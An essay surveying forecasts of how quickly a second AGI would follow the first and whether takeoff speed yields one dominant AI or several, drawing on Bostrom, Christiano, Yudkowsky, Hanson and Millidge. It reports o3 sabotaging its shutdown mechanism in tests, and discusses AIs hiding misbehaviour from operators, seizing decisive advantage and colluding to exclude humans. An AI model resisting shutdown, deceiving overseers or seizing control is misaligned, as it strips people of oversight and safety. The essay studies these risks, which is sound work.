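# After the first AGI: how soon a second would follow, and whether a slow takeoff leads to a struggle between several

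## What counts as a first and a second AGI, and what a slow takeoff is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Many of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. If one of them succeeds, how soon would a second AGI appear? And would the speed of AI progress after the first AGI decide whether the two end up in a struggle, with each other or with humans?

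Forecasters give very different answers. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because they mean different things by "slow", "second" and "soon".

### AGI, superintelligence, takeoff and takeover

Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A lower threshold means an earlier date for the first AGI. It can also change which project gets there first, since AI ability is uneven and two systems can have different weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, so its arrival may have no clear date, and any count of months from that arrival would be equally imprecise.

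Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Genewein and colleagues set their own, very high threshold. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and ability grows rapidly as a result. Takeover is a separate event in which an AI or group of AIs seizes control from humans. Humans could still be in charge when takeoff ends, and an AI could in principle seize control early in its takeoff.

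### What makes a takeoff slow

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). "Slow takeoff" (or "soft takeoff") now mostly means one that lasts years, which Bostrom would have called moderate, and in which weaker AI is already changing the world before the strongest arrives. A "fast" or "hard" takeoff now means one that lasts days to months and starts from a world that AI has not yet transformed.

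In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for a slow takeoff that economists could apply. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, every growing economy would pass, since any one-year doubling falls within a longer interval in which output also doubles.

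An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent global rate, doubling takes more than two decades. So even a slow takeoff involves several years of growth at about six times the normal rate, followed by even faster growth.

A toy calculation shows what affects the test's result. It assumes that human output stays fixed at 1 and that AI output adds to it.

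- If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output (the total goes from 2 to 4). Over the four years before that, the total rises from about 1.01 to 2, so a little ordinary human growth is enough to complete a four-year doubling. The takeoff just counts as slow.
- If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Over the previous four years the total has grown by about 12%. The takeoff counts as fast.

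In both cases, AI output grows along a smooth exponential curve. Whether the takeoff counts as slow depends only on how steep the curve is and how much AI adds to the economy before it dominates. In real economies, people and AI systems can also make each other more productive, which would make growth come earlier.

AI Impacts looked for historical cases that would fail a generalised form of the test, meaning cases where output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. It found two. World output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. By this standard, every acceleration of the last five thousand years was slow, including the Industrial Revolution. That is some reason to expect the next one to be slow too,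 but not a strong one, because there have been few accelerations and any estimate of output in 4,000 BC must be rough.

"Slow" is a bad name for this. According to CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, Christiano compares a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. If the original took about 150 years, that means eighteen months to fifteen years. A post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that people predictably take the word to mean powerful AI is far away, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. As the title suggests, a slow takeoff may even produce the strongest systems at an earlier date than if AI stayed marginal until one sudden breakthrough, because weaker systems would already be speeding up research.

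The smooth/sharp wording refers to continuity, which people often confuse with speed. CeSIA treats speed as how quickly AI improves, and continuity as whether the improvement follows a trend that people could have extrapolated. Progress can be fast but continuous, with ability doubling every month along a predictable curve, or slow but discontinuous, with an occasional unforeseen jump over years of small gains. Both speed and continuity affect the gap between a first and a second AGI. A jump can put one project far ahead of rivals that were level with it the week before. On a smooth curve the rivals are already close behind, and the gap depends on how far a short delay sets them back.

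### What a second AGI could be

Most people picture a rival laboratory's system, which other engineers have trained separately for other owners. Its date depends on how far behind the rival is. ("How long rivals have taken to match a first success" goes through the record.)

The second AGI may well come from the same laboratory as the first, because AI companies replace their models often and could finish the next version before any competitor catches up. The new version would not necessarily be a rival to the old one. But it may have different goals if the company changed the training, and companies usually retire the old version when the new one arrives.

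An altered copy could follow much sooner, within days. Somebody would only need to train the first AGI's parameters a little further for a new customer or purpose, which takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training.

A stolen copy of the first AGI is exactly as capable as the original was on the day of the theft, but the thief still needs enough chips to run it. If the first AGI is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, any number of people can get a copy without stealing it.

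For the same course of events, the time until a second AGI can be a few days or several years, depending on which of these the speaker means. Forecasts that look contradictory are therefore sometimes compatible.

### Why a thousand copies may be one actor

Running the same AGI many times over is easier still. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system's memories and code can be copied without loss, and that identical copies can pool what they learn by exchanging raw training signals. CeSIA adds that if the world already has plenty of suitable hardware when the first powerful system appears, many copies will probably exist almost at once. Genewein and colleagues say a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. Counting each copy as another AGI would make the question of how soon a second would follow trivial.

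Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two legal scholars and a philosopher, offer a reason for this kind of counting in *How to Count AIs*. They want to know whom the law should hold liable when an AI does harm. Their test is whether the AIs share goals, and they explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, because the other carries on for both. They are then in effect one agent, and only a penalty on the pair will work.

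By the same reasoning, a thousand copies that pursue one aim strengthen one side in a struggle without adding another. But copies could end up competing if each has a goal about itself. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and Arbel and colleagues note that an AI could likewise want to be the one that helps its user. Copies that serve two companies with opposed interests could also end up competing.

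Evidence on how real systems treat their copies is thin. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than "yourself", and models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That may be right, but the "machine" wording made a difference only for o3, and a model can react to a dramatic sentence in a prompt without having a settled attitude to its copies.

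The essay *The Pando Problem*, named after a grove of aspens in Utah that share one root system, argues more generally that many ideas in AI safety rest on assumptions about individuality that come from human experience, where one body means one agent. With AI, there may not always be a fact about how many agents there are, and goals are the most useful guide to who might fight whom.

### Soon, faster and more

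People who expect a struggle tend to say that other AGIs will follow the first quickly and at a growing rate. This combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others.

Whether the second AGI arrives soon is a separate question from whether the intervals between later arrivals shrink. If new AGIs appear 6, 12, 18 and 24 months after the first, the second arrives fairly soon, but the intervals stay the same. If they appear after 24, 36, 42 and 45 months instead, the intervals shrink every time, but the first AGI is the only one for two years.

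The remaining claim, that the number of rivals strong enough to matter grows, doesn't follow even from the other two together, because the first AGI keeps improving while others arrive. Suppose that every project improves at the same pace once it has an AGI, and that a rival can compete with the frontrunner (the project or AI that is ahead at a given moment) only if it is less than twelve months behind. Suppose also that new AGIs appear 8, 14, 18 and 20 months after the first. The second arrives soon and the intervals shrink, but only the AGI from month 8 can ever compete with the first, even if more then arrive every week.

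If "matter" means the power to do serious harm rather than to resist the frontrunner, a system a year or more behind could still matter, because it might be able to attack a power grid. Each newcomer would then add to the danger for humans, even if it had no chance of winning anything for itself.

### How to measure a lag

The lag is the time between the first project reaching a level of ability and the second reaching it. Measuring the lag in months can be misleading.

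Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines spending on chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, the frontrunner has 1.8 times the effective compute of a project three months behind. If AI research sped up until tenfold growth took one month, the frontrunner would have a thousand times as much. One would expect a three-month lead to give it an overwhelming advantage only in the second case.

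Conversely, a project that trails by a factor of three is about six months behind at today's pace but about two weeks behind at the faster one. Projects can therefore reach AGI closer together in time just because progress has sped up, even if the followers are no closer to the leader in ability. Anyone who cites shrinking gaps as evidence that the leader is losing its lead should say whether they mean gaps in time or in ability.

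Whether a struggle follows depends largely on how the lag between the first and second AGI compares with the time the frontrunner needs to act on its lead. A three-month lag is more than enough if disabling a rival takes a week, but if it takes two years, the rival will have its own AGI long before the frontrunner can disable it.

### What a lead could be worth

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, stresses that this depends on the situation, since a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party might have to be safe from every existing and future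 attack. A frontrunner that could wreck its rivals' data centres but could not survive their retaliation would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

An outcome is unipolar if one AI, or one group controlling it, ends up without serious rivals. The extreme case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A sufficiently strong world government would qualify, even without AI. An outcome is multipolar if several AIs or groups of comparable power persist. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls the two outcomes AI monotheism and AI polytheism, and describes the second as a roughly stable balance, or at least a long period, with many different AIs of broadly equal power.

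CeSIA expects a fast takeoff to favour a unipolar outcome, because the first system to improve quickly could pull ahead of the rest, and a slow takeoff to favour a multipolar one, because others would have time to catch up. This is only a tendency, since CeSIA also lists secrecy between projects, regulation and economic incentives as influences, and any of these could keep one project ahead during a slow takeoff or let several stay level during a fast one.

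A strong second AGI also does not guarantee a multipolar world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* classes the scenario *AI 2027* as monotheistic, although in one version of that story the leading American AI merges with its strongest Chinese rival rather than defeating it.

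## The view that the first AGI wins before a second one matters

The simplest argument for a single winner compares how long takeoff lasts with how far behind the second project is when takeoff begins. If the first AI gets from human level to superintelligence before anyone else has an AGI, no rival AI will be able to stop it. Bostrom made this comparison in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. The best-known reasons for expecting such a short takeoff come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone.

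### Takeoff length against lag

Judging by past technology races, Bostrom takes a lag of a few months to a few years as typical. ("How long rivals have taken to match a first success" looks at those races.)

A takeoff of days or weeks is much shorter than that, so the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. Near ties could happen, but Bostrom doubts that even close surveillance would make them common. Some projects have better staff or stumble on better ideas, and a rival that watches the leader closely may still need months to switch to the leader's approach. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on the chapter, asks why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. A rival that stole a complete copy could, so the argument depends on the leader keeping its secrets throughout takeoff.

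A takeoff of many years or decades is longer than the usual lag between projects, so several would go through it together, and probably none would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A takeoff of months could end with either one dominant project or several competing ones.

Suppose that the second project is six months behind, and that takeoff multiplies ability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate.

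- If takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader has a superintelligence 23 weeks before the rival has an AGI. Even a lag of six weeks would give the same winner.
- If takeoff lasts five years, the rival starts when the leader is a tenth of the way through. From then until the leader finishes, the leader is only about twice as capable (1,000 to the power of 0.1 is roughly 2).

The steady rate matters a lot in the second case. Bostrom expects takeoff to speed up, and compares the projects to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap grows once the first is over the top and accelerating down the other side. In his example the lag is again six months, but takeoff lasts a year. The leader takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The leader then reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

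The length of the slow part doesn't affect this margin. If the crossover came in month 57 instead of month 9, the leader would finish in month 60, still three months before the rival reached the crossover in month 63. So the lag should be compared with the final sprint, if there is one, rather than with the whole takeoff. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* makes a fuller case that one project could win a slow takeoff.

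Bostrom argues for a fast takeoff by treating the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. In one of his illustrations, human effort doubles the AI's ability every 18 months until the crossover, when the AI's own effort starts to count too. That effort grows with the AI's ability, so the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover the AI is a thousand times as capable.

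If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival when it reaches the crossover, and about 260 times as capable by the time it has improved a thousandfold. But this model assumes that the AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more capable. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work of improving itself, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two projects' capabilities never changes. Bostrom offers both versions only as illustrations, so they show how a runaway lead could arise but don't establish that one will.

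Followers can also copy the leader, which normally limits its advantage. Bostrom thinks copying stops helping once they fall too far behind, because the leader's methods may no longer work on their older systems. If the leader is an AI working for itself, it also has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire.

### From a lead to lasting control

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had such an advantage, or been able to get one. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it, and an arms race followed.

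Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might show less restraint, one of which is its attitude to risk. A state will not usually stake all its territory on a 10% chance of expanding tenfold, because extra territory is worth less to it the more it already has. An AI's goals may not have such diminishing returns. If it values ten times the resources ten times as much, it should take the gamble whenever the chance of success is above 10%.

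Another is internal unity. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, so every member has a reason to keep to the existing rules. A unified AI has no factions, so this constraint doesn't apply to it. A large enough technological lead would also make conquest easier, perhaps so easy that the leader could disarm everyone else without killing anybody.

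Rivals would limit how long the first AGI could wait before acting. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but an AI that knew a second AGI was six months away would have to act soon or face something like an equal. Even a cautious AI that would otherwise wait might then decide that waiting was riskier. An enforceable agreement could remove that pressure, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include such an agreement.

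These arguments are much stronger for an AI that acts on its own than for one that obeys a company or a government. When people control the AI, they decide whether to use its lead, and their caution and quarrels again affect that decision. There is also no guarantee that an AI will value resources without limit or that its copies will stay united. Bostrom claims only that the usual restraints on using a lead may be missing.

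The nuclear precedent may also be weaker than it looks. Another reader of KatjaGrace's post points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. If so, the United States never had a decisive advantage, and we can learn little from its restraint about how a power with one would act.

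### Why weaker systems might matter little

Most of the dispute is about how fast takeoff will be. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds AGI, someone will build a slightly worse version, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would be almost as strong militarily. The first AGI would then face rivals nearly as powerful as itself. Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point, and the two later argued over it in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

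Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors, but thinks that one with 95% of the technology could have almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but useless. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if that average is 0.999, and grows by about the same factor if it is 1.001. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, below which each improvement leads to less than one more and the process dies out.

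Christiano replies that an AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it can improve itself about as fast as they can improve it, doubling its ability in something like a year, and sees no reason this would happen only once it can double in ten seconds. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate, adds that AI has no equivalent of the neutron loss that can stop a nuclear chain reaction, so any system that keeps finding improvements will eventually reach high ability, whether quickly or slowly.

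This seems right about the reactor analogy. Human researchers already keep AI progress going, and AI tools speed it up. But progress could still become extremely fast. Christiano describes doubling times falling from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. If they kept halving, the first three doublings would take 21 months, and all the later ones together would take another three. By then, a six-month lag would be very large.

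Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so simple changes that would have helped with both went unused for a long time, whereas AI developers want useful systems and would make such changes as soon as they could. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change opened up many fields at once, and developers could run into a change like that too. Human evolution shows that such jumps are possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they happen when thousands of well-funded people are looking for them.

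Regulation could also keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy. Yudkowsky notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. An AI that ignores the law wouldn't have to wait years for approval, as a self-driving car might. Christiano finds it unlikely that every country would turn down better factories, robots and chips. This disagreement matters less to who wins than either of them suggests, because companies can use AI to speed up their own research without asking a regulator. The leader could therefore have rivals close behind it even if the wider economy had barely changed.

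A small gain in ability can also produce a large change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has a reason to behave, because its operators would catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. Christiano generally answers such cases by arguing that if one system can reach superintelligence in a day, another system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. This doesn't quite work here, because the earlier system might have held back to avoid detection. A month is also much too short for rivals who are six months behind to catch up. To rule out a single winner, Christiano has to repeat the argument for earlier, slower systems until takeoff lasts longer than rivals need to catch up.

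Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how well markets work. Christiano expects companies to put so much money into every promising approach that nobody can pull far ahead. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was far better than earlier programs, which Christiano attributes to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers. Yudkowsky replies that big industries leave gaps. Many companies were investing in better software at the time, he says, but no other team of about fifteen people with similar corporate computing power was trying to build anything like AlphaGo. He thinks the decisive AGI prototype could likewise be built outside the main work of a trillion-dollar industry.

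Smooth trends can't settle whether the first AGI would win before a second one matters, because they may not track the abilities that would decide it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 changes all of society. Researchers can extrapolate how well a language model will predict text, but they can't tell which score goes with the ability to invent a superweapon. Christiano offers to predict gradual change in any measure Yudkowsky prefers, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. The challenge is fair, but neither measure shows when an AI could disable its competitors.

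### What the view needs, and the record up to 2026

Speed alone produces a single winner only if the last stretch of takeoff is shorter than the lag between the first and second projects, and no theft or leak closes the gap sooner. The leader also has to turn its ability into power over everyone else before the gap closes. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team could steal resources, or would only need to defeat the world's armies. Christiano thought governments would more likely confiscate the assets of such a successful firm. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain. Larger investment therefore makes it easier for a frontrunner to outgrow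 everyone else, even as it makes a lone, obscure inventor less likely.

Up to 2026, several companies have developed and sold AI models of similar ability, rather than one company building a lone prototype. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. In 2021 Christiano predicted rapidly growing investment, and coding assistants that would start out bad and improve gradually until they made programming much faster. Yudkowsky said that a world with trillions of dollars in AI investment and revenue sounded close to "prohibited" on his model.

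This is evidence against Yudkowsky's view but doesn't refute it. If a boom on this scale had an even chance under his view and was nearly certain under Christiano's, the boom should halve the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who began at four to one for Yudkowsky should now be at two to one.

The evidence can't do much more than that because both views predict steady progress until a threshold that nobody has yet crossed. World economic growth also hasn't begun to speed up in the way Christiano's slow takeoff requires. If a one-year doubling of world output began in the next year or so, a four-year doubling would hardly have time to come first, so the takeoff would count as fast. Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

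Some progress has also been faster than Christiano expected. He guessed that revenue from an early coding assistant such as OpenAI's Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most about $320 million by 2026. By the end of 2025, individual coding tools were earning at a rate of more than $1 billion a year. Christiano and Yudkowsky also bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. This supports Yudkowsky on the speed of progress, but it doesn't support the idea that one project will be alone in the lead, because two companies reached gold at the same olympiad.

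## The view that many comparable AIs arrive together and no one wins outright

Christiano expects the frontier to stay as crowded as it was at that olympiad, up to AGI and beyond. His view requires only that the rivals be good enough and numerous enough that the leader can't overpower all of them, even if none is as good as the leader.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse AGI will come first because the worse version of a technology is easier to make, so somebody usually makes it earlier. Before there is an AI that can do all of a scientist's work, there should be one that does most of it, or one that does all of it but costs more and makes more mistakes.

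Many people will want AI that falls short of AGI. A drug company would pay for an AI that does most of a chemist's job, and an army would pay for one that finds most of the holes in an enemy's network. Developers will therefore sell such systems as soon as they work and spend the income on better ones. By the time the strongest AI arrives, companies and governments will already rely on AI that is almost as strong, so the frontrunner will face opponents nearly as able as itself.

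An AI's advantage depends on how strong it is compared with everything else around at the time. Christiano thinks even a fairly crude AGI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018, but he doesn't expect AGI to arrive in a world like that. Suppose an AI can break into any network that only humans defend. If banks and armies have already spent two years using slightly weaker AIs to find and fix their own weak points, the same AI will get into far fewer of their networks.

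As historical support, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites British economic output, which follows a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution. This is decent evidence that whole economies change gradually, but weaker evidence about who is ahead, because individual firms can rise and collapse without noticeably changing the national total.

The argument also depends on developers selling what they build. Christiano expects them to, because a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it. In wartime, selling might strengthen an enemy, but he thinks allies would still share with each other until at most a handful of factions were left. KatjaGrace doubts that projects will struggle to decide whether to sell or hoard, because one option will probably be obviously better, and gives the example that the inventor of writing would have been foolish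 to keep it secret to seize power, however promising it looked.

Writing is an easy case, though, because it is nearly useless to someone who has no one to write to. An AI that can do research is useful to its owner even if nobody else has it. The owner would sell mainly to pay for chips and electricity, and might have less need to if investors were willing to fund years of private use.

Even if only one company has the technology, it could also create a world with many AIs by selling it. KatjaGrace describes a developer that sells versions of its AI to many organisations, with each version modified for the buyer's goals. Together, the copies might be far more capable than humanity without forming one side in a struggle.

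### How big a jump one project would need

Christiano's estimate that a team with $1 billion would have to become 10,000 times as productive comes from comparing the team with the world economy. World output in 2014 was about $80 trillion. If the team's output grew in step with its productivity, a 10,000-fold gain would bring it to $10 trillion, or an eighth of the total, which Christiano called a "modest fraction" in the comments. A 1,000-fold gain would bring it to $1 trillion, less than the world's armed forces spent that year. So a 10,000-fold gain is roughly the point at which the team would become a great power, and its output would still be much smaller than everyone else's combined.

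A project with a share *s* of the world's relevant resources has to be (1 − *s*)/*s* times as productive as the others to match their combined output. That is 999 times for a share of 0.1%, 19 times for 5%, and 4 times for 20%. These multiples are relative, so if everyone else's AI becomes ten times as productive while the project works on its breakthrough, the project needs ten times as large a gain. KatjaGrace notes that such outside progress is likely in Bostrom's model, because most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast.

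Christiano allowed for one exception, in which the relative value of resources changes abruptly, for instance because AI research goes from a small part of the economy to the most important part. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then suddenly hold 90%. The change would have to surprise most people, since others would have time to buy in if it were slow. Christiano thought this unlikely in 2014, and the investment boom of the 2020s has made such a surprise less likely, because investors already compete for AI chips and researchers.

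### Why Hanson expects improvements to spread

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by asking what makes AI better. In *Shared AI Wins* and other posts from a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small parts that developers can add or replace separately). If progress comes mostly from content, developers who follow common standards can buy and copy each other's improvements. The AI industry as a whole might then grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the others.

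Yudkowsky thought that AIs would be too different from each other to share much. If two AIs each learned what an apple is, he argued, each would store the concept in a form the other couldn't read. Hanson replied that researchers build incompatible systems because they want to publish something new, while commercial developers try much harder to make theirs compatible.

Hanson also asked how many big architectural insights a lone project would need. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. That seems right for the kind of project Yudkowsky had in mind, one too small for anyone to notice. A team spending $1 million a year would become as effective as one spending $1 trillion, still a small part of the world economy. Hanson's argument is much weaker against today's largest AI companies, because a company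 that already spends $100 billion a year would need only about ten doublings to reach the equivalent of $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output.

Hanson thought that past accelerations in growth gave some reason to watch for another sometime in the next century, one that would make growth 100 to 1,000 times faster within a few years. He guessed that the economy might then double in anywhere from a week to a month. Sharing would also have to be fast in such an economy, because a licensing deal that took half a year to negotiate would come much too late.

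*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of the case. Hanson argues that to take over, a small project's AI would have to become better at innovating or stealing than the entire rest of the world, including all the other AIs. He lists fifteen reasons to doubt that this would happen, including that architecture has made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research and that better algorithms seem to depend on better hardware. One reader complained that Hanson states his claims flatly when the sources he cites are much less conclusive, and Muehlhauser agreed.

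In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson bases this view on his belief that intelligence consists of many tools, each only partly general, and that it improves through many small changes, as living things and industries do. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, he says he would reconsider if citations in AI research turned out to be unusually lumpy, with a few papers collecting a far larger share than the top papers do in other fields.

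A lumpy advance can still spread. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, was a big step, but Google researchers published it in 2017 and every competitor adopted it. Citations also don't capture breakthroughs that a company keeps secret, which would matter most here.

The success of language models is mixed evidence for Hanson. He underrated general architectures. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and developers have since come a long way by doing something very like that. But he was right when he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models are trained on most of what people have written, and most of that content is available to more than one company.

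Hanson's 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* considers whether one AI might take over everyone else's work because a single large system is more efficient. Marx and Engels expected something similar under capitalism, where a monopolist would take over each industry and the monopolists would then merge into a few giants. Most scholars now disagree. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise it usually does better to buy from someone else. Hanson sees AI the same way, and likes the engineer Eric Drexler's picture, in which different firms supply many specialised AI services.

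The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems that people assemble from parts, and expected a single general agent to outperform Drexler's services at most tasks. Shah has been closer to right than Drexler so far, since the same language model now translates, writes code and answers questions. But several companies sell such models. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law-review article, describes the industry as highly innovative despite having only a few companies. If that continues, there may be a handful of comparable AIs rather than thousands.

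In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson put the chance of a lone AI suddenly growing powerful enough to take over at much less than one per cent. He argued that this would require a big sudden advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a project that keeps a powerful technology secret for long, each of which is rare. His scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so the figure excludes other unipolar outcomes, such as a company or government openly pulling ahead and using its AI exactly as intended.

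### What keeps the balance, and for how long

Hanson thinks trade and law keep the peace. Conflict destroys the resources the parties want, so even selfish agents do better by making deals and enforcing property rights. Developers who worry that someone else will succeed first can swap shares in each other's projects. The peace should last as long as the strongest parties gain more from the legal system than from breaking it.

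Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who contrasts AI monotheism with AI polytheism, bases more of the argument on coalitions. Like Bostrom, Millidge compares how fast the leader improves with how far behind its rivals are. In January 2026, when Millidge was writing, training a new model took three to six months, so a leader a few months ahead would complete at most one or two rounds of improvement in that time. A small head start could still compound for years, because an AI with more resources can use them to gain even more. Large human organisations eventually lose this advantage to infighting and poor communication, but an AI made of cooperating copies might not.

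Millidge thinks the other AIs would stop such a leader by joining forces, as people do in strategy games like *Civilization*. Suppose four AIs have 30, 25, 25 and 20 units of power. The leader can beat each of the others individually, but any two of the others together have at least 45. Players who realize the leader could beat them one at a time combine against it, and in Millidge's experience they usually end up in two almost equal blocs. If growth has diminishing returns and the AIs care about relative power, this balance could last indefinitely.

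But the coalition has to form before the leader outgrows it. If the leader doubles its power every month and the other three double theirs every two months, the leader overtakes them combined in about two and a half months. An AI company might hide a breakthrough for that long, whereas players of *Civilization* can see roughly how strong everyone is. Millidge accepts that extremely fast growth would break the balance, and calls confident predictions about any of this foolhardy.

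One AI may also have a later chance to win. Millidge suggests that an AI that could stop the others from launching self-replicating probes might get almost all the resources beyond the solar system, even if its rivals survived on Earth. It would have to keep up the blockade for thousands or perhaps millions of years.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that resisting domination is easier than achieving it. A rival only needs to find something that counteracts what the leader has, not match all of it, and can work on this while the leader is still turning a discovery into power. For example, chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb didn't explode until July 1945, and even then the United States didn't control the world.

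Wu also expects physical limits to slow the leader down. As an example, Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts, against about 20 for a human brain. The example is weaker now, because a year later DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played much better on a single machine with four specialised chips. Wu claims only that a balance could be stable for a significant time, and says that it need not last for ever.

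### Many AIs can still leave humans out

A balance of power between AIs is little evidence of how much power humans have. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has pointed out that many AIs can shut humans out, as a single AI can. Each AI might be too weak to dominate the others but still much stronger than any human institution, in which case the AIs would settle matters among themselves.

Hanson answers that AIs would hesitate to rob or kill humans because that would threaten the institutions that keep the peace between the AIs. Yudkowsky replied that the AIs could easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. This seems like a serious problem for Hanson's argument. Human societies have often protected the property of full members while taking it from everyone else, and AIs that can inspect each other's code may find it easy to agree on who counts as a member.

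*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* grants Hanson's premise of peaceful growth and widely shared progress, but argues that keeping humans alive will still become a less and less profitable use of resources, so they will depend on property rights holding for a very long time. As a precedent, it cites farmers displacing nomads by force.

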